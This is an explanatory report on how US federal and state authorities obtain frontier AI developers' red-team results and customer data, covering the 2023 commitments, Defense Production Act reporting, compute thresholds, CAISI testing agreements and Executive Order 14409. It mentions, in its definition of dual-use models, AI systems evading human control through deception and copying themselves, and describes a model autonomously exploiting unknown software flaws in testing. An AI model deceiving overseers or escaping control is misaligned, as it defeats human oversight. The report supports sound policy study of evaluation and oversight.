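# Government access to AI developers' red-team results and customer data

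## What governments ask AI developers to hand over, and why

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have asked AI developers for information they would otherwise keep private. Governments want red-team results, which are the findings of deliberate attempts to make a model show dangerous abilities or break its own rules. They also want customer data, meaning records of who rents the computing power that can train a model, and of who uses a finished model and for what. Some of these requests are based on statutes or executive orders, and others on voluntary agreements. Nearly all concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Only a few companies build these, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

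### From training run to release

A developer makes a frontier model in two stages. During pretraining, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts a huge body of text and other data well. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Along the way, engineers save copies, called snapshots, and test them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a technical report on a model from early 2026, also mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Testers need such a version because they can learn little about what a model is able to answer about pathogens if it refuses every question on the subject.

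A developer starts learning what a model can do during training. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The public learned of the model on 7 April, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

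OpenAI's Astra followed a similar course, but publicly. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. It published its first notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the next day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had confirmed the "critical" rating by the time it made the model generally available on 3 September.

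These gaps of roughly six and four weeks understate the developer's head start, because each begins when the company already had a working model and test results. Some models are also never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal Anthropic model, apparently more powerful than the company's best released one, which staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, so a government that waited for launch before requesting information would miss it.

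### What a red-team result looks like

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The rawest result of this testing is the transcript, a full record of what the tester typed, what the model answered and which tools it used. Graders turn transcripts into scores. The developer's staff then weigh the scores and write a judgement of the risk.

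In the biology and chemistry tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists in virology, biosecurity and weapons defence used the model to work out catastrophic scenarios, then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. A 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

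In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did poorly at designing DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and evade gene-synthesis companies' screening systems, meeting all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

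Anthropic drew two written conclusions from this evidence. As a precaution, it treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It also judged that the model cannot replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop new ones. The scores alone would not have settled the second point, and Anthropic relied heavily on reviewers' comments, which described few original ideas, weak strategic judgement and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten.

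How much a government learns therefore depends on which layer it receives. A written judgement gives the company's opinion, and a score lets the government compare the model with last year's. But an outside specialist who wants to know why one chemist gave a 0 and two colleagues gave high marks has to read the transcripts. Transcripts are also the riskiest layer to share, because a transcript of a successful test may contain the instructions that everyone hopes to keep out of circulation.

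### The July 2023 commitments

The first broad American request for red-team results was voluntary. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies. The American National Standards Institute's notice *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments, of which the first two matter most here.

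Companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope. The topics included biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

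"Work toward" is a weak commitment, and the rest of the document does little to strengthen it. The White House named no office to receive results and set no format, deadline or penalty. The promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The testing promise applied to public releases, so it would not cover a model kept inside the company, as Anthropic's Model 2 has been. Companies also agreed to publish their safety evaluations, but dangerous-capability findings only as far as was responsible, so officials might see some results that the public would not.

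The companies meant their 2023 commitments to last until regulation on the same issues took effect. The commitments did not include sharing information about customers. Three months after the companies made them, Executive Order 14110 made part of them compulsory. In June 2026, well after that order was repealed, Executive Order 14409 set up a new voluntary arrangement.

### Compute customers and model users

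Customers who rent computing power are easy to confuse with customers who buy access to a company's own AI models, partly because one company can serve both, as Google does.

A compute customer rents computing power from a cloud provider, possibly to train a model. The provider knows who pays, how much hardware they use and for how long, so its records can reveal that somebody is training a large model without telling anyone. The White House sought to detect such training through the customer provisions of its 2023 order. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Each report would give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. For accounts opened through foreign resellers, the order listed names and addresses,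 means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses behind each login. None of this information shows what the model can do. A developer with its own data centre also does not appear on any cloud provider's customer list, which may be why the order separately required owners of very large computing clusters to report them.

A model user is a person or firm that uses a developer's finished model through an app or a programming interface. The developer holds the records on these users, which can include their conversations. Developers already sort users by risk for their own purposes. Anthropic gives vetted individuals and organisations a version of its model with looser safeguards in fields such as biology, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter refusals for accounts the company assesses as higher risk.

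The argument for keeping customer records longer is that misuse may be visible only across a series of requests. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic is moving toward 30-day retention of data on its most capable models because a hacking campaign or a bioweapons project can consist of requests that each look harmless. Another, more everyday reason in the commentary is that intruders take over a customer's account and use it to attack that customer's own systems.

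A proposal for government access to "customer data" is hard to assess unless it specifies which data it means. The term can refer to a list of firms renting thousands of chips, which is sensitive but ordinary commercial information. It can also refer to a month of conversations with an assistant, which can contain medical worries, legal trouble and unpublished work.

### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

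Many reporting rules define which models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The best-known threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

The 2023 order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, and at a third of it, the run would take about five weeks.

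Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities appear only once a model exists. The two are linked by scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve fairly regularly as developers use more compute on them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) therefore treats the threshold as a first filter that selects models for closer attention, such as capability tests. The threshold also places little burden on almost all other developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

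The American threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the frontier of the time, which Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put between 10^25 and 10^26. It therefore covered only the next generation of models, whose abilities are difficult to predict, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act, which therefore covered models at the frontier.

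The American threshold was also a stopgap, which the White House meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. It covers developers who have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in state bills back to Biden's order.

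*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the compute threshold arbitrary and argues that smaller models, trained with fewer resources, can also set a frontier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports the use of thresholds but still describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk".

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that two publicly available models had passed 10^26 operations by April 2025, and about 30 had passed 10^25. It forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. A threshold set before any model had reached it would then cover dozens, many of them far behind the leading models. The 2026 order relies on a classified measure of hacking ability instead of compute.

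### The reasons governments give

Early warning is the reason officials give most readily and the one best supported by the events of 2026. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's maintainers need time to fix them before attackers get the same tool. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument for a review window before release, which may help agencies detect vulnerabilities and ways to abuse the model earlier. Mythos Preview increased political support for the idea. After its restricted release, CSIS recounts, a White House that had campaigned against AI regulation briefly explored having the government review the most capable systems before deployment.

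Defence planning overlaps with early warning but has a longer horizon. The 2023 order invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on the industrial base for defence, and cited national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. The White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to strengthen government networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Officials can prioritise that work better if they know which attacks a coming model makes easy.

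Governments also ask for information so they can enforce their rules. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to one million dollars per violation. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including unreleased ones. Without some evidence from inside the company, a regulator could compare the published framework only with the company's own account of its compliance.

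The last reason is foreign rivalry, which makes customer data relevant. A foreign group might rent American machines to train a model, use an American model to plan an attack, or copy one by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The White House's 2026 order made it policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Ten days later, CSIS reports, the government issued an export-control directive blocking non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. A company can obey such a directive only if it knows its users' citizenship.

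Governments need test results for early warning and customer names to track foreign training runs. Early warning requires no customer names, and tracking requires almost no information about tests, so a government that cites "national security" for both hasn't explained why it needs either kind of data.

### Who receives the information, and a timeline

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre does much of the technical work in Washington. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "CAISI" below means this body under any of its names. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

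The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, then reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The terms of access are also partly secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed its voluntary testing framework. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had still not released the text.

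The main dates between July 2023 and December 2026 are:

- 21 July 2023: White House voluntary commitments
- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110
- 20 January 2025: rescission of Executive Order 14110
- September and December 2025: California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act
- 7 April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409
- August 2026: US voluntary testing framework; EU AI Act enforcement for frontier models
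- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra
- October 2026: US reversal on UK AISI testing
- November 2026: reports of CAISI staff answering to the White House

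## Compulsory reports to Washington under the Defense Production Act

For less than fifteen months, companies building the largest AI models in the United States were legally required to give the federal government their red-team results. President Biden created the requirement on 30 October 2023, in section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, and President Trump ended it on 20 January 2025. Biden's legal basis was the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, later administrations have used it for products as different as missiles and baby formula.

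### The duty in section 4.2(a)

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The White House defined such a model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, and works in many contexts. It also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become good at them. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with such an ability counted even if safeguards made the public version refuse to use it.

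A company in this group had to report its current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it. It had to say who owned and who held the model's weights and how it protected them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. It also had to hand over its red-team results and describe anything it had done in response.

The White House wanted these tests to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to "influence real or virtual events", and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim wording did not require companies to run tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a pathogen had nothing to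 report about that risk.

The order also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A separate part of the order dealt with cloud companies' foreign customers.

The reporting duty applied to most models only if their training used more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

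### The survey of January 2024

The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls and surveys defence suppliers, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford's Hoover Institution that companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model, according to a Wired story carried by Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. Her description was much broader than the order, whose threshold exempted nearly every language model that then existed.

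The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), published on 29 January, said that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" reports, "especially AI safety test results". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described the exercise more modestly, as a "pilot survey".

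By September 2024, Commerce had received initial responses from major developers and providers of computing power, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. These responses probably contained more about plans and security than about dangerous abilities. BIS acknowledged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so few companies can have had a finished model above it, let alone test results for one.

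### The September 2024 proposal, step by step

BIS wanted to replace the one-off survey with a standing duty to report. It published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and gave the public a month to comment. The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to anyone located in the United States, and to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It defined companies to include universities and research centres. A foreign developer with no American entity would not have had to report.

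As a first step, a company would email BIS four times a year, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, to say whether it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run or cluster purchase above the thresholds. For example, a company that decided in March 2025 to start a large training run in August would have to report the run in its 15 April notice, which covered plans up to 15 October.

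BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them, and another 14 each time they still fell short. If BIS only wanted clarification, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for longer. In the August example, BIS could have had a full set of answers by late May, more than two months before training began.

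The questions had to cover training plans, weights, security and red-team results, as in the order, but the proposal said they "may not be limited to" those topics. A company could therefore know its deadlines in advance but not everything BIS would ask. A company that stopped doing reportable work still had to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

This timetable worked much better for reporting plans than for reporting test results. The rule did not require a company to report an alarming result when it found one. If the rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, BIS might have heard about the training run months earlier. But the next quarterly notice after Anthropic's staff began using the model would have been due on 15 April 2026, eight days after the public announcement, and detailed answers could have taken another month. For OpenAI's Astra, the first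 notice after the company's August finding about hacking abilities would have come six weeks after the release. BIS could have got results sooner by asking a well-timed clarification question, if it had learned from an earlier answer when to expect them.

### Red-teaming, the burden and the penalties

BIS copied the order's very broad definition of red-teaming, which mentions "flaws and vulnerabilities", harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and the risk of misuse. The definition covers tests of whether a model helps with nerve agents and tests of whether it writes insulting jokes about one religion more readily than about another.

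The proposed rule would have required companies to report the results of "relevant" red-teaming, but it did not define "relevant." The regulatory text also dropped the order's reference to NIST guidance. BIS planned to specify the format later, in instructions to each company, so the proposal did not settle whether the agency would receive transcripts, scores or a written summary.

BIS expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The estimate looks low for a company that has to collect security details and test results from several teams and then have lawyers review them. Even at ten times the hours, the cost would be small compared with that of a frontier training run.

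The proposal named no penalty, but under section 705 of the DPA, a person who wilfully fails to comply can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for these companies and far below the million dollars per violation in California's SB 53. A possible prison sentence may matter more to the executive responsible for the report, but prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was wilful, and a late or vague answer would seldom meet that test.

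Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can face a penalty for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS intended to use the number it already had for its ordinary industry surveys, which would have spared it a new clearance. Using that number tied the AI reports more closely to the existing survey programme, and the legal dispute was about whether they belonged in that programme.

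### How large a cluster the limit described

BIS kept the headline numbers from the order but changed the details around them.

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same threshold, in a separate survey |
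| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Network speed within the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster | One data centre | No such condition |

Because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, a reasonable assumption is that a training run achieves 40% of a cluster's theoretical peak speed. A cluster exactly at the limit then performs 0.4 × 10^20 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second, and it reaches the model threshold in

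10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, had a peak of about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the limit corresponded to about 100,000 H100s, as many as the largest clusters of that year contained. BIS told companies to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and to ignore sparsity, a shortcut that lets a chip skip zeros and doubles its advertised speed. But it did not say how precise the numbers had to be. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 chips would have been enough to reach the limit. Two companies with identical hardware could therefore have reached different conclusions about whether they had to report.

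By 2026 the largest clusters far exceeded the limit. A cluster at the limit, about 100,000 H100s, draws roughly 140 megawatts, including its servers and network. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment at the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 drew about 946 megawatts, nearly seven times as much. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the site probably exceeds the limit at least tenfold. A cluster ten times the limit, running at 40% of peak, would reach 10^26 operations in about three days. A developer with such a cluster could plan, start and finish a reportable run between two quarterly notices, and BIS would learn of it only afterwards.

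The reporting thresholds for computing clusters and training runs applied independently. A cluster at half the limit would not be reportable, but it could train a reportable model in 58 days. BIS did not make clear whether a developer had to add up successive training runs on the same model. Its definition of training covered both pretraining and later fine-tuning, while the reporting duty applied to "any" single run above 10^26 operations.

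### Whether a survey law can support standing reports

Section 705 lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administering or enforcing the Act. Congress specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to Commerce, which had passed it on to BIS.

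BIS had surveyed industries under this section for years, but most of its surveys ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. Thea Kendler (2024), who signed the proposed rule, had told a Senate committee in July that Commerce's job under this part of the Act was to analyse "the health of U.S. industrial base sectors". The law firm Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) noted that BIS already had authority for industry surveys and that the rule would add mandatory reports at regular intervals.

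In the Federal Register notice, BIS argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models in case it had to encourage more production. BIS also said the government had to know how developers tested their models, because a model that failed inside a weapon could kill people. For similar reasons, it wanted to know how well developers protected their models against sabotage. Finally, BIS argued that enemies or terrorists might use the models and that the defence industry had to prepare. It used this argument to justify asking for test results on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.

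The argument is weaker for some questions than for others. Industrial surveys are meant to count the companies and clusters that can produce a militarily useful technology. Questions about reliability and security also make sense for software that the armed forces may buy. How much a commercial chatbot helps a terrorist is less closely related to industrial capacity, although the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. BIS tried to connect the two by saying that the results would help it decide whether the defence industry needed new investment. That is possible, but officials gave a simpler reason in public. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press in January 2024 that agencies wanted to know AI systems were safe before companies released them. Critics could have quoted this in court as evidence that the government's real aim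 was product safety.

A coalition of 20 state attorneys general took the broadest position. The Utah Attorney General's office summarised it as saying that the DPA lets a president order production for military defence but not supervise the development of a new technology. This is a poor reading of the Act because it describes the power to direct production and leaves out section 705, which concerns information. "Supervise" also exaggerates what BIS proposed, since the rule gave the bureau no power to delay a release, demand changes or set a safety standard.

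Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had a better point when he complained of "expansive, invasive, and novel requirements that Congress never expressly enacted". Congress had never voted on AI reporting. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also criticised the reliance on a Cold War law. Grabow (2026) argues more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general economic tool by stretching the meaning of national defence.

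But a law can cover a technology that Congress never imagined, and section 705 refers to "reports" and "records" without limiting them to a single occasion, so the regular schedule probably did not invalidate the reporting requirement. A challenger might have invoked the Supreme Court's rule that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance, but a questionnaire for at most 15 companies is unlikely to qualify. The *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024 would have helped challengers more, because in it the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. However, the words "in his discretion" in section 705 expressly give the President some latitude.

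BIS would probably have won a legal challenge over reporting on clusters, training plans and the security of weights, and it had a fair case on reliability tests. The findings about weapons were the most useful part of the reports for public safety but had the weakest legal support. If BIS had used the reports to decide which models could be sold, it would have acted entirely outside the Act.

### Compelled reports and free speech

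The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Critics of the order worried about both. According to Fox News, the attorneys general warned that federal control over AI could become a way of "censoring responses in the name of combatting 'disinformation'". They feared that a company required to explain its model's outputs to a federal agency might change them to please the agency, even without an order to do so.

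This objection is weak for most of the report. Companies routinely have to give the government facts about their accounts, emissions and accidents. The number of operations in a training run and the address of a data centre are similar facts. BIS would have received them in confidence, so no company would have had to publish a message it disagreed with.

The objection has more force where the government asks for judgements on disputed subjects. In September 2024, a week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. BIS risked a similar ruling because it included discriminatory outputs in its definition of red-teaming and asked for tests on influencing "real or virtual events".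 It could have reduced the risk by asking only about weapons, hacking and loss of control. A court could also have struck down only the disputed questions and left the others in force.

No court ruled on either dispute before the order disappeared.

### What happened to the rule and the data

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service records. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of the new order (90 Fed. Reg. at 8240). Three days later, Trump issued another order directing agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

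BIS never issued a final rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from November 2024. BIS appears not to have published a formal withdrawal. In practice the proposal is dead, because the order that called for it is no longer in force and no company has to send the quarterly notices.

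Commerce has not said publicly whether it kept the survey answers, destroyed them or passed them to another agency. The DPA protects their confidentiality, so that protection did not end with the order. Any answers that remain describe the models and plans of early 2024 and would be of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

Trump left the DPA in place, so an administration could use it to demand reports again. In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House to demand reports on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). This narrower list would avoid most of the free-speech problem, but it would also concentrate the reports on the subjects where section 705 gives the least certain support.

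Another difficulty is that Congress must keep renewing the survey power. The Act has a sunset clause, and the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 among the four exempt provisions. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the Act lapsed from October to November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports that Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026. Congress later extended it to 30 September. A stopgap spending law then moved the expiry to 11 December 2026, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The law's funding runs out the same day, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

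In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would provide a longer renewal. The bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the expiring provisions to September 2031. It would also put more emphasis on public health events in the definition of national defence, which might strengthen the case for collecting red-team results on biological weapons. As of mid-August, it had no companion in the Senate. That month, senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework", and asked the administration to work with Congress on a public one.

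## Voluntary testing agreements and the June 2026 executive order

The Commerce Department can also get red-team results more directly, by testing the models itself. Since 2024, developers have lent models, often before release, to CAISI, a small centre within NIST. CAISI's staff choose the questions and see the answers, whereas the Defense Production Act reports would have relied on the developers' own tests. But CAISI cannot require companies to provide a model, so it sees only what they agree to share.

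### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave CAISI access to the company's major new models before and after public release. CAISI planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements, and with the companies to research ways of measuring and reducing risks.

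Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. A company could therefore deliver a model late, or never, without breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House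 pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither statement lists the terms that changed. In its 2024 announcement, NIST promised to work with the British on feedback, but its 2026 announcement does not mention them.

CAISI's legal position is also weak. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) noted that when the centre signed the new agreements, Congress had not yet written it into law, although some members had drafted bills to do so. A Commerce Secretary who lost interest in testing could probably redirect or close the centre without a vote in Congress.

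Meta was the most prominent American developer without an agreement. *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (Reuters, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 23 June, based on four people, that the administration was pressing the company to submit its models for voluntary review. A spokesperson, Francis Brennan, said Meta expected to sign soon (The Next Web, 2026). Six weeks later, Meta attended the White House meeting on the new testing framework. The companies at the meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Meta therefore seems to accept government testing in principle, but it is unclear whether it has signed its own agreement with CAISI.

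### From delivery to report

When one of the five companies with an agreement has a model almost ready for release, it must give CAISI access before testing can begin. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A thorough test also needs the version with safeguards intact, since customers will use that one.

NIST has not specified whether developers send CAISI the model weights or let it query the model on the developers' machines. If a company keeps the weights, nobody can steal them from the government, but the company may be able to see the testers' questions, which can be secret in a classified test.

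The agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified environments, where a weapons specialist can compare a model's answers with what the government knows. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies had not released. That is about two a month since the first agreements, although an evaluation can range from a short battery of questions to weeks of expert probing.

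After testing, CAISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides how to respond. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no power under the agreements to order a repair or delay a launch. If its testers found two weeks before release that simply rewording a request defeated a safeguard, the company could fix the problem, postpone the release or go ahead anyway.

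It is much less clear what the government keeps. The agreements support information-sharing and are meant to show officials clearly what AI can do, so agencies presumably retain at least the conclusions. But NIST has not said whether agencies may store transcripts, how long they may hold a model, or whether they may use hacking techniques the model reveals during a test. Agencies have reason to want to use such techniques. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

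### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its new agreements. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to design a testing arrangement. They had to consult Commerce, which already had agreements with five developers, but Commerce did not lead the work, and the order does not name CAISI.

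Under clause (a), the departments had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others.

This benchmark tracks danger more closely than a count of training operations does, and because it is secret, developers will find it harder to tune a model to it. But a developer can no longer work out in advance whether its model will qualify, as it could with the 10^26 threshold. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that gave expert help with pathogens but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold. The government would then have to rely on the CAISI agreements to examine it.

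The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not rely on developers for money. But they depend on the government, and some already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check, so they would probably be better at finding flaws in the benchmark than at resisting a director who wanted a particular answer.

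Under clause (b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, clause (b)(ii) allows the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", outside organisations that get a model early. The government must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property, guard against misuse by insiders, and accept limits on use and disclosure.

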